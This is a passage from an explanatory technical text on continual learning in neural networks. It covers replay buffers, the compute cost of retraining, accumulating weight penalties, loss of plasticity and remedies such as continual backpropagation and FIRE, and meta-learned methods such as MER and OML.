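Mixing old and new data is a reasonable default for when to replay. Revisiting an old task is worth trying when its gradient conflicts with the new task's, provided the developer also checks how this affects the newest task. If the developer can choose the task order, Ding and colleagues' results favour starting with tasks that have clear, widely shared features. The evidence comes mainly from small synthetic networks, and their experiment suggests that order makes little difference when the tasks have almost nothing in common.

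## Why does the balance get harder as the sequence grows?

Most of the experiments so far used between two and twenty tasks. With more tasks, every substitute for the old loss becomes less accurate or needs more memory or compute, even when no two tasks conflict badly.

### Less of each task in the buffer

A buffer of 500 examples holds 100 per task after five tasks but only five per task after 100. If each task has ten classes, at least half of the classes then have no stored example. Reservoir sampling also leaves some tasks with fewer examples than others. After 100 tasks of equal size, any given task has about a 0.7% chance of having no examples left in the buffer, and the chance that this has happened to at least one task is roughly even.

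A buffer that always discards its oldest data fails more suddenly. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs learned to park in perpendicular bays and then in diagonal ones. One used SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on a buffer of past experience. For the first million steps, the buffer still held the perpendicular-parking data, so the program was in effect training on both tasks and kept its old skill. Then new data began to replace the old, and from about step 1.25 million the program got worse at perpendicular parking.

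The alternative is to let the buffer grow. *Beyond Expert Replay* (2026) stores 100 recorded frames from each old task for its robot models, so the buffer holds 900 by the tenth task. But half of each training batch comes from the buffer, however many frames it holds. If every task gets the same number of training steps, the model trains on each stored frame a ninth as often during task ten as during task two. Extra storage therefore helps less and less without extra computation.

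Over a short sequence, replay can recover most of the lost performance. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a language model trained in five stages scored 6.16 points below one trained on everything together. A modest replay budget closed 3.80 points of that gap, and two larger budgets closed 5.25 and 6.09.

### The cost of retraining on everything

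If training on one task takes one unit of compute, training on 20 tasks one after another takes 20 units. Retraining on all the data after each new task takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units. In general, retraining this way on T tasks takes T(T + 1)/2 units, so 100 tasks take 5,050 units instead of 100. Replay that matches each batch of new data with an equal batch of old data takes 39 units for 20 tasks, because every task after the first takes twice the compute. Retraining only after every fifth task takes 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50 units, but the model doesn't learn the newest tasks until the next retraining.

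Measurements of training time and accuracy follow the same pattern. Chavan (2023), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Industrial Continual Learning Scenarios*, compared four incremental methods on part of ImageNet with a baseline that appears to be repeated joint training. The baseline took 261 hours and 33 kilowatt-hours and averaged 83.7% accuracy. The incremental methods took 55 to 180 hours and averaged 68.6% to 72.4%. The most accurate of them ended with 213 million weights, against 11 million for the baseline, so it saved time partly by using more memory. The accuracy gap can be smaller. In some benchmarks in *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025), replay did about as well as full retraining.

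Long sequences also increase the compute needed to choose a method. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compares 90 configurations over up to 100 tasks. Running them all to the end would take 9,000 units of compute, even with no retraining on old data, so the search drops half of them after ten tasks and keeps only ten for the full sequence. It drops none earlier because the configurations barely differed in pilot runs with five tasks, the point at which many comparisons in this field stop.

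### Penalties and errors that add up

Weight penalties need no buffer and no retraining, but they restrict changes to the weights more with each task. Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and task t has the loss ½(θ − cₜ)². With a correctly accumulated penalty, learning task t moves the weight 1/t of the way to cₜ, which is half the way for the second task but 1% for the hundredth. For these losses, the shrinking steps are correct because they keep the weight at the joint optimum, the average of all the cₜ so far.

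In a large network, the same stiffness can rule out good solutions. Fisher values are never negative, so the total on each weight can only grow, and it grows too fast if a method counts early tasks more than once. Suppose a random 5% of the weights are important to each task. After 20 tasks, 64% of the weights are important to at least one task, and after 100 tasks 99.4% are. A solution to all the tasks may still exist, but a diagonal penalty can keep training from reaching it, as it did in the two-weight model. Online EWC's fading factor γ limits the build-up. With γ = 0.9, the total never exceeds ten tasks' worth, but early tasks lose their protection.

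Errors in the substitute for the old loss also carry over from one task to the next. Suppose the one-weight network is trained with the single penalty, which keeps only the latest solution as a record of the old tasks, and that each solution is recorded with an error of e, always in the same direction. If every task counts equally, the weight ends up e(t − 1)/2 from the joint optimum after t tasks. That is 2e after five tasks, 9.5e after 20 and 49.5e after 100. The distance grows because λ, the strength of the penalty, increases with each task, so an error of the same size has more effect. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, but the typical distance after 100 tasks is still nearly 6e.

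Keeping λ = 1 throughout would hold the total error below e, but the early tasks would gradually lose weight in the loss. A developer with an imperfect record of the old tasks can therefore limit the accumulated error or keep the early tasks at full weight, but not both.

How fast this happens depends on how good the record is. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), a robot learned a series of sandwich-making tasks. Without protection, it left out the steak in the first task after learning one more task, dropped the bread off the plate after three, and completed no step at all after four. With replay of either stored or generated examples, it could still complete the first task after four more, but it lost some precision and sometimes let a fried egg or a slice of cheese slip. Generated examples were no worse than real ones here,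 but four further tasks are too few to show whether their errors would build up.

### What would perfect continual learning require?

Some of these troubles might seem to be faults of particular methods. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, argue that they reflect a general limit. Their definition of continual learning covers almost any method. After each task, the algorithm passes on its weights θ and any other information I that it likes, such as a buffer, Fisher values or old outputs. They then choose a standard, for example an average error of at most ε, and let Sₜ be the set of all weights that meet it on task t. The algorithm is optimal if, for every sequence of tasks from some permitted collection, its weights satisfy

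θₜ ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₜ

after every task t. In other words, the weights must always lie where all the sets overlap.

In their first theorem, Knoblauch and colleagues prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets Sₜ can be any polytope (a region with flat faces) or any of a family of surfaces called tropical hypersurfaces. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. An algorithm that can always find a point in the overlap of two sets can also tell whether they overlap, and the proof relies on earlier results that deciding this is NP-complete for such shapes.

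Their illustration, a linear model that must predict every example to within ε, is less convincing. Each example puts two linear inequalities on the weights. A learner that stored all the inequalities could use linear programming to find weights that satisfy them, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. So for linear models the obstacle seems to be memory rather than computation. For neural networks, fitting even a single dataset can be NP-hard in the worst case, but gradient descent usually fits the data anyway.

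The second theorem, about memory, matters more for practice. In the two-weight model, the weights after task A are (1, 0), but every pair with w₁ = 1 also solves A. If the next task requires w₁ + w₂ = 0, the learner must move to (1, −1) to solve both tasks. If it requires w₁ + w₂ = 3, the learner must move to (1, 2). The learner needs a record of the whole line w₁ = 1, because the next task isn't known in advance and the weights (1, 0) alone don't show which moves keep task A solved.

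The general version groups together weights that would pass and fail exactly the same tasks. An algorithm has perfect memory if, for every group that still meets the standard on all past tasks, it can recover at least one member. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal algorithm must have perfect memory under fairly mild conditions. The main condition is that, for any group, some sequence of tasks would rule out all the others. After such a sequence, an algorithm that had lost track of the group could not find weights that meet the standard on every task, even though they exist.

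A learner can sometimes remember past tasks perfectly without storing all their data. For linear regression with exact solutions, it needs only the sums of XᵀX and Xᵀy over all the tasks. However many tasks there are, these sums contain five distinct numbers for a model with two weights and about half a trillion for a model with a million.

The theorems leave a lot of room for approximate methods. They cover only algorithms that forget nothing on any sequence from the collection, even the hardest. Neither theorem shows how much accuracy is lost by forgetting a little, and a narrower collection of tasks can make the problem much easier. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with guaranteed quality, and that nobody had yet tried to derive one for continual learning. They also think the memory theorem explains why replay had been beating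 weight penalties. A replay buffer provides a rough record of which weights still work, though a very rough one with five examples per task, whereas a penalty relies on an assumed shape for that region of weights.

### How much does the sequence add to the buffer?

If a method's performance comes mostly from its buffer, a network trained only on the buffer should do nearly as well. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) tested this with *GDumb*, which stores images as they arrive, keeps the classes balanced, and trains a new network from scratch on only the stored images whenever it has to make predictions.

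On five CIFAR-10 tasks, with one pass over the data and no task labels, GDumb reached 35.0% accuracy with 200 stored images and 61.3% with 1,000. Ordinary replay reached 27.5% and 41.3%. GDumb's advantage disappears when methods can train repeatedly on each task. In Buzzega and colleagues' tests, which allowed this, both replay and DER++ scored higher than GDumb with 200 images.

The table shows how sequence length affects accuracy on CIFAR-100, given in percent and averaged over the sequence. It compares GDumb with two replay methods that train one network through all the tasks. iCaRL combines replay with distillation, and BiC corrects the bias towards new classes.

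| Method | 20 tasks | 50 classes, then 50 tasks of one class each |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 58.8 | 44.2 |
| BiC | 63.8 | 47.1 |
| GDumb | 45.2 | 58.4 |

Over 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images, the network carried forward had clearly retained more than could be learned from the buffer alone. Over 50 one-class steps, it did worse than GDumb, a fresh network trained on the buffer, even though the buffer grew by 20 images with each class, so the number of images per class did not shrink. The many updates caused the damage. Part of GDumb's lead may come from the strong data augmentation it used throughout. One of the two versions of PODNet, a newer method, scored slightly higher than GDumb, at 61.4%, so not every method that carries a network forward falls behind on long sequences.

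GDumb can only be as good as its buffer. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) presents a method that stores no images. It passes the pixels through a fixed random transformation and trains only a simple classifier on the result. With a single pass over the data, this consistently beat features that deep networks learned as the data arrived. *RanDumb*, another account of the same method, adds that GDumb does especially badly when it can store few examples. As the sequence grows, any fixed buffer eventually has room for only a few examples of each task.

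### Five hundred tasks

In *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023) built a much longer test from computer-generated shapes. Each of its 500 tasks adds ten new shapes in many positions, sizes and orientations, and the network has to recognise every shape seen so far. The accuracy of EWC, synaptic intelligence and distillation on new inputs fell rapidly after only ten tasks.

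Replay lasted longer, but its accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks, even with a buffer of 20,000 images and twice the computation of the other methods. By the end, the buffer held four images for each of the 5,000 shapes. Dziadzio and colleagues argue that a larger buffer would only postpone the decline, because with a fixed amount of computation the network would train on just a fraction of it.

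Their own method changes what the network has to learn, rather than how it balances old and new tasks. It stores one standard image of each shape and trains a network to work out how a new image has been moved, turned and resized. The method then undoes those changes and picks the closest stored image. Each new shape adds an image to the store, but the network's job stays the same, so a new task has little to overwrite. Accuracy improved over the sequence. After 200 tasks, the method could add 1,000 shapes it had never trained on, using one image of each, and classify them with 93% accuracy while keeping all the old shapes as possible answers.

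This demonstration was run under ideal conditions, because training used the exact position, size and angle of every shape and a clean reference image of each. Photographs don't come with that information. Still, the demonstration shows that the length of the sequence matters less when the part of the problem that gradient descent has to learn stays the same.

### Relearning old tasks from a few examples

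All these tests score a network on old tasks without letting it retrain on them first. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) let the network train on up to ten examples of a task before testing it on that task, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did when they measured relearning. They used sequences of 5 to 20 image tasks and tested the network on every task, past and future, after each stage.

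Without reminder examples, plain training often scored close to chance on old tasks, and replay did far better. After five examples, plain training recovered most of its lost accuracy and came close to replay. Tasks the network had never learned improved much less from the same number of examples, so the network must have retained something about the old ones. This suggests that, for a long sequence, a system could keep a few examples per task and train on them only when that task comes up again, which would take less computation than replay. The system would have to know which task it faces and have time to adapt, so this wouldn't work in the usual class-incremental setting.

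The same test exposed a cost of penalties that the usual measure missed. Accuracy on each task just after learning it was about the same for every method. But when the researchers tested how well the network picked up future tasks from ten examples, EWC got steadily worse after the first few tasks of the 20-task sequences, while plain training and replay improved slightly. This fits the picture of a penalty that ties down more weights with every task. (Networks with no penalty can also lose the ability to learn, for different reasons.)

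Inamdar and colleagues criticize many studies of methods that train the learning procedure itself for stopping at fewer than ten tasks, and say these methods often don't scale to longer sequences. Their own sequences stop at 20 tasks, which is long by the field's standards but far short of 500.

### Twenty-five products at Bosch

Real sequences are rarely as long as the synthetic ones, but they last for years. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies models that predict when machines at Bosch, the German engineering company, will need maintenance. Over five years, 25 product configurations entered production. The older ones stayed in use, so the model had to keep working on all of them, which makes this a domain-incremental problem. If training on one configuration's data is one unit of work, retraining on all the configurations so far each time a new one was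 added would take 325 units, while training on each configuration once would take 25. The machines also produce too much sensor data to keep it all.

The study compared continual-learning methods with fine-tuning on the newest data, domain adaptation (which adjusts a model to a new data source), online learning and a separate model for each configuration. The continual methods predicted better than these baselines and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40%. Maintenance costs are a more useful measure than average accuracy because a missed breakdown and an unnecessary repair have different costs.

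The saving is relative to alternatives that don't try to approximate the joint loss, so it doesn't measure how much performance Bosch gives up by not retraining on everything. The study combines continual learning with robust optimisation, which trains a model to perform well under unfavourable conditions, and some of the gain may come from that. A sequence of 25 related products from one manufacturer is also fairly easy, since the model doesn't have to tell apart thousands of classes, as it must on Infinite dSprites.

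## Can a network lose the ability to learn new tasks?

Over a long enough sequence of tasks, a network trained in the ordinary way, with no penalty on changing its weights, often gets worse at learning new tasks, even when it doesn't have to remember the old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Weight penalties that accumulate across tasks can cause a similar decline by holding more and more weights in place.

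### What the joint loss leaves out

The joint loss averages over the tasks seen so far, so it has no term for future tasks. Two networks with the same joint loss can therefore differ greatly in how well they will learn the next task.

A simple example is a network with two hidden units that computes y = max(0, a·x₁) + max(0, b·x₂), where max(0, z), known as ReLU, is a very common choice for the nonlinear step. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1, and any network with a = 1 solves it, whatever b is. Task B has the input (0, 1), also with target 1. If b = 0.1, the gradient of B's squared error with respect to b is −1.8, and training raises b until the network solves B. If b = −0.1, the second unit outputs 0 and would still output 0 after any small change to b, so the gradient is zero and the network never learns B. Researchers call such a unit dead.

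The loss on task A is zero in both cases, so changing λ or adding replay would not reveal the difference. Objectives with a plasticity term wouldn't reveal it either, because they measure learning on the current task, not the next one.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) defines a "plasticity gap" as the network's loss on a task minus the lowest loss any setting of its weights could reach. On task B the lowest possible loss is zero, so the gap is 0.81 with b = 0.1 and 1 with b = −0.1. The gaps are similar, but gradient descent can close only the first, so the definition also accounts for how efficiently a training method reduces the gap.

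### Two thousand pairs of ImageNet classes

Psychologists reported loss of plasticity around 2000, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gave the most thorough demonstration in modern networks. The researchers paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to make a long sequence of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they reset a convolutional network's output weights to zero, trained the network for 250 passes over 1,200 small images, and tested it on 200 others. They tested it only on the task it had just learned, so they measured the diagonal of the accuracy matrix over thousands of tasks. The tasks do not get harder on average, so a falling diagonal means the network is learning less well.

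The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task its accuracy had fallen substantially at all three learning rates shown, to about the level of a linear network or below. At some learning rates, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, so someone running a short test could have concluded that plasticity was improving.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. They always used all the data for every class so far, so the loss counted both old and new classes. The network was at first more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. It had trained for 4,000 epochs in total, compared with 200 for the fresh network. Its accuracy on a class didn't depend on when the class had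 been added, so forgetting doesn't explain the shortfall, and even a perfect old-task term in the loss would not have prevented it.

In reinforcement learning the decline can happen without a change of task, because the learner's own behaviour keeps changing the data it receives. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a surface with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every episode. They attribute this to the network both forgetting how to walk and losing the ability to relearn it.

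### Dead units, large weights and redundant features

To find out what had changed inside the networks, the researchers used a sequence of 800 handwritten-digit tasks that needed less compute. Each task had its own fixed shuffle of the pixels. Three things changed as learning got worse.

The share of dead units grew, reaching as much as 25% with one learning rate. The weights also grew steadily. Large weights tend to make the loss curve much more steeply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. The hidden units also became more redundant, which lowered the "effective rank" of their activations. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the activation matrix's singular values, after scaling them to sum to 1. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while scaled values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. A network with a low effective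 rank has fewer distinct features to use when it starts a new task.

These symptoms don't fully explain the decline. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, made the decline worse but left all three measures about the same as in plain training. Networks trained with Adam did badly on these measures, with about 60% of their units dead.

### Resetting little-used units

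A new network has small, random and varied weights, and training gradually destroys that variety. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps putting some of it back:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step.
2. Update a "utility" score for each hidden unit: u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|, where h is the unit's activation and the sum runs over its outgoing weights.
3. At a very low fixed rate, choose the unit with the lowest utility in each layer, skipping units that the method has only recently reset.
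4. Give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates. Because a new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, adding it doesn't disturb the network's outputs. In the two-unit example, the method would replace the dead unit and draw a new b. If b is positive, the network can learn task B. If b is negative, the unit is dead again, and the method will eventually replace it.

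Continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and sustained accuracy over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the 5,000th task it was only slightly more accurate than a network started from scratch, but it reached its best accuracy in 10 epochs, while the new network took about 125. Two simpler methods also did well on ImageNet: L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, and Shrink and Perturb, which also adds a little noise. On the shuffled digits, both worked only within a narrow range of settings.

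But the resets can erase old skills, because the utility score reflects only current data. Suppose the two-unit network has learned task A and now trains on B. The first unit outputs 0 on B's input, so its utility shrinks by 1% per update and falls below 1% of its former value within 500 updates. The unit then has the lowest utility in the network, although task A depends on it entirely. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address forgetting, and suggest a longer-term measure of utility as a possible remedy.

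### Do larger models avoid the problem?

Those networks were small, and larger ones lost less plasticity on the shuffled digits. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested the effect of size on real text. They trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that represents words), on eight languages in rotation. Each turn used 5 billion new tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each cycle they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly the copy's loss fell, and then discarded it.

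All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 5- and 12-million-parameter models began to decline straight after the first cycle, but the 83-million model declined only after the seventh. Before that point, training on other languages helped, and it helped larger models more. The onset roughly followed a power law,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token turns before the decline starts. With the unrounded exponent, 0.8269, the formula gives:

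| Parameters | Turns before decline | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 | 40 billion |
| 100 million | 54 | 270 billion |
| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion |

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore delays the decline by a factor of less than seven. The last two rows are extrapolations, and the 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times as large as the largest in the experiment. But the extrapolations fit earlier work that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite, in which models with a billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

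The effect was also a small percentage change in learning speed, much less severe than the collapse on ImageNet to the level of a linear network. Differences between languages often hid the effect, so the researchers had to compare only languages that help equally with Vietnamese.

The models lost plasticity even when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so plasticity loss doesn't require a change of task. The 27-million model became worse than at its first test after 475 billion tokens of mixed training and after 320 billion tokens of training in rotation. The first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other, so these figures don't show that rotation is more harmful.

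None of the usual symptoms tracked the decline in plasticity. In the 53-million model, the average weight grew while learning was still improving, and in the 106-million model it shrank for a dozen cycles while learning got worse. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million model became nearly inactive, but the 12-million model, which lost plasticity more severely, had no such rise in inactive units after its fifth cycle.

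### Does gradual change protect a network?

Many experiments on plasticity switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, varied only how abruptly the tasks changed. In their main test, a small network memorised random labels for images of digits, with new random labels for each task. With abrupt changes, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

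For gradual changes, they blended the labels using a coefficient α that rises from 0 to 1 in equal increments. During the first half, the old labels shift toward equal probabilities for every class, and during the second half, those probabilities shift toward the new labels. Where labels can't be blended, they trained on a mixture of old and new examples and raised the share of new ones step by step.

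Smaller increments preserved more plasticity. Switching in a single jump caused accuracy to decline sharply after about 20 tasks. Two jumps of 0.5 delayed and reduced the decline, and increments of 0.02 kept accuracy almost perfect. When a small language model learned a sequence of cipher tasks, abrupt changes caused a decline that began at about 12 tasks, and gradual mixing again prevented most of it.

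Liu and Mou explain this by the shape of the loss. If the loss changes slightly, its minimum moves slightly, and gradient descent can follow it. After a large change, the old weights may lie near a poor minimum of the new loss. Their proof assumes that each small change only applies a linear transformation to the weights before computing the old loss. The new loss then always has a minimum as good as the old one, but this isn't guaranteed for real tasks.

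Gradual change also does not fully prevent the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues trained tiny networks on a problem in which one input bit flipped at intervals, and the networks' errors still rose, in some cases to the level of a linear model. The language models trained on an unchanging mixture declined too. Abrupt change therefore seems to worsen the loss without being its only cause. A developer who controls the order of the data can introduce a new task gradually, but as with loss smoothing, this requires old data alongside new, and too long a transition impairs learning.

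### Forgetting and plasticity in one account

In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trace both forgetting and loss of plasticity in language models to the effect of one training step on the probability of some other answer. This effect is approximately the dot-product term that also describes interference between tasks.

One paper distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In a "collision", a few training tokens strongly contradict what the model confidently predicts. The paper measures this by the squared length of the difference between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities, which can't exceed 2. If the model gives 95% to a wrong token and almost nothing to the right one, the value is about 1.9. Skipping tokens with values above 1.5 or 1.8 protected old skills and changed the score on the new mathematics task by at most 2.6 points.

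In "erosion", many weak conflicts add up. After one model trained on 50,000 worked mathematics solutions, it ignored an instruction to reply with just a letter on 63.7% of multiple-choice questions, up from 11.4%. Its accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.1%. Skipping the tokens above 1.5 only lowered the share of ignored instructions to 55.1%. Changing the headings in the training data from "Question" and "Answer" to "Problem" and "Result" lowered it to 31.5%, and the model learned the mathematics just as well.

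One explanation for loss of plasticity is that the readout comes to pass little of the learning signal back to earlier layers. The readout's weights form a matrix w with one row per token. The learning signal g is the difference between the right answer and the prediction, and the earlier layers receive it only as wᵀg. Suppose a task requires the model to raise one token's score and lower another's, so g = (1, −1). The signal passed back is then the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ratio ‖wᵀg‖²/‖g‖² is 1. If training on other data moves the second vector to (0.9, 0.1), the ratio falls to 0.01, so the signal reaching the earlier layers is a tenth as large.

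Ren and colleagues first fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, for 20 epochs each. The readout shifted towards whichever task was current, and the later tasks became slightly harder to fit, but the model lost little plasticity. This agrees with Dohare and colleagues, who expect plasticity loss to matter less when a network learns only a few tasks.

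The effect was clearer in a longer run. After about 100 million tokens of medical text, models learned mathematics, programming and question answering more slowly, but did not slow down on further medical text. Restoring the original readout recovered part of the lost learning speed, and it helped most where the ratio had fallen most (a rank correlation of 0.83). This evidence does not cleanly separate forgetting from a lost ability to learn. The models already knew some mathematics and programming, so forgetting part of it may have slowed their learning, and the original readout may have brought back old knowledge. The Vietnamese test is less open to this objection, because the rotation never included Vietnamese.

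### Resetting weights without erasing old skills

Restoring the old readout also discards what it has learned since, and other resets discard learning too. One version of Shrink and Perturb moves every weight part of the way back to its starting value, θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀, where λ is the strength of the reset, not the old-task weight. A small λ restores little plasticity and a large one erases useful knowledge, so a developer has to search for a good value.

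Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, state the balance as an optimisation problem. For each weight matrix W, find the matrix W̃ that minimises

‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

The squared distance stands for stability, because networks with similar weights compute similar features. The constraint stands for plasticity and requires the matrix to pass on signals equally strongly in every direction, as some good initialisations do. Han and colleagues prove that nearly meeting this condition limits the curvature of the loss, keeps the effective rank high and prevents units from becoming nearly inactive.

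The exact solution is W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−½), which keeps W's singular vectors and sets all its singular values to 1. If W doubles signals along one axis and shrinks them to a tenth along the other, the solution is the identity matrix, at a squared distance of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 from W. A 90° rotation also satisfies the constraint, but its squared distance is 6.01, and it would scramble the features that later layers rely on.

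FIRE approximates the solution by dividing W by its overall size to get X, then repeating X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX) five to ten times. Each repetition moves the singular values closer to 1. For example, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. For one image network this took 0.06 seconds. DASH, a competing method that uses the data to choose how much to shrink the weights, took 69 seconds.

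The main tests added data in stages and kept all the earlier data available. When images arrived in ten equal portions, accuracy dropped sharply after each reset with DASH or a full restart, but hardly at all with FIRE. FIRE had the best results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. DASH did better than FIRE when a transformer trained on a tenth of CIFAR-100 and then on all of it. Continual backpropagation did poorly overall, which suggests that keeping units active helps a network fit new data more than it helps it perform well on unseen examples.

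Han and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.1 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web pages. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse an unmodified model did in the second. FIRE did well even after the longest first phase, and without tuning it beat a tuned version of Shrink and Perturb. A complete restart did worse than no reset, because losing the learned knowledge hurt performance more than regaining plasticity helped. In reinforcement learning, with one reset halfway through training, FIRE beat Shrink and Perturb on three Atari games but clearly beat a complete restart on only one.

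FIRE's measure of stability counts every weight equally, like the uniform penalty that EWC was designed to improve on. This did little harm in these tests, because training on all the old data could repair any damage from the reset. Han and colleagues did not test FIRE with restricted access to old data, where the repair would depend on a small buffer or some other substitute for the old loss.

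## Can a network be trained to balance old and new tasks itself?

In every method described so far, a person designed the rule that protects old skills or restores plasticity. A network can also learn such a rule from many short sequences of tasks. The developer trains the network on the tasks in each sequence in order, then scores it on both old and new tasks. After each sequence, training adjusts whatever controls the learning, such as the starting weights, so that the network scores better on later sequences.

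Researchers call the learning within one sequence the inner loop and the adjustments between sequences the outer loop. The loss that drives the outer loop is a meta-objective. In its simplest form, the outer loop looks for the φ that minimises the average, over many sequences, of

L₁(θ_T) + L₂(θ_T) + … + L_T(θ_T)

where φ is whatever the outer loop can change, and θ_T is the network that the inner loop produces from φ after learning tasks 1 to T. This is T times the joint loss, measured after the network has learned the tasks one by one. Computing it takes data from old tasks, but usually only during the practice phase, known as meta-training, when the developer has all the data. The finished learner can then face a new sequence without storing old examples.

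In the two-weight model, an outer loop can find starting weights that prevent forgetting. Suppose every sequence is task A followed by task B, the inner loop runs gradient descent until the error is zero, and the outer loop can only choose the starting weights. If w₂ starts at s, training on A leads to (1, s), and training on B then leaves an error on A of (1 + s)²/4. Starting from s = 0 gives the usual 0.25. The outer loop would choose s = −1, because training on A then ends at (1, −1), which already solves B.

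This starting point only helps with that particular B. If B's target were 2 instead of 0, starting from s = −1 would leave an error of 1 on A, four times the error from s = 0. If half the sequences used each target, no starting point would beat s = 0. The outer loop could do better by adjusting the learning rates. If w₁ learns at a ninth of the speed of w₂, only a tenth of B's correction goes to w₁, whichever target B has, and the error on A from s = 0 is 0.01. But task A then takes about nine times as many steps to learn. If the inner loop allows only a few steps per task, the outer loop has to balance learning A quickly against preserving it while learning B, and the balance it finds depends on the sequences it was trained on.

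### Three early versions

The simplest meta-objective covers only two examples. A small step on example i, with learning rate α, lowers the loss on example j by about α(g_i · g_j), just as it would for two tasks with gradients g_i and g_j. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, turn this into an objective:

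L_i + L_j − α(g_i · g_j)

Riemer and his co-authors propose Meta-Experience Replay (MER), which looks for weights at which gradients conflict less often, whereas GEM corrects each conflict when it appears. Minimising the last term of the objective directly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. MER avoids this by taking a series of steps on single examples, mixing the newest one with examples from a replay buffer, and then moving the weights only part of the way from where they started to where the steps ended. Repeating this approximately minimises the objective. MER runs while the network learns the real sequence, with no separate practice phase.

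On 20 tasks of rotated digits with 200 stored images, MER averaged 77.4% accuracy and GEM 67.4%. With 5,120 stored images, MER's lead shrank to two points. MER's objective is designed to raise the dot product between the gradients of new and past examples, and the average rose from −1.65 with ordinary replay to slightly above zero with MER. Not all of MER's lead over GEM comes from this, since replay without the meta-learning step also beat GEM.

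Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, use the outer loop to learn features. Their method, Online-aware Meta-Learning (OML), splits the network in two. The lower layers turn an image into features, and only the outer loop changes them. The upper layers learn in the inner loop, one image at a time and one class after another. The outer loss measures the network's error on a random sample from the whole sequence. Its gradient passes back through every inner step, which takes a lot of computation for a sequence of 1,000 images, so on images Javed and White split the sequence into five-step pieces and pass the gradient back only within each piece.

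OML was tested on Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 images of each character. The network learned 50 new characters in turn, with no protection against forgetting. It reached 64.7% accuracy with OML's features, 21.2% with fixed features from ordinary pretraining, and 4.6% when the whole pretrained network kept learning. Each image activated only 3.8% of OML's feature units, compared with 38% after ordinary pretraining, although the objective has no term that rewards this. When fewer units respond to each image, two images share fewer weights and interfere less.

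The third method returns to the starting weights. Spigler (2019), in *Meta-learnt priors slow down catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, extends model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which finds starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. The extension uses sequences of n tasks and the outer loss

(1/n) · Σᵢ [Lᵢ(φⁿ) + Lᵢ(φⁱ)]

where φⁱ is the network's weights after task i. The second term scores each task just after the network learns it, and the first scores it again at the end of the sequence. One term therefore measures plasticity and the other stability, with equal weight.

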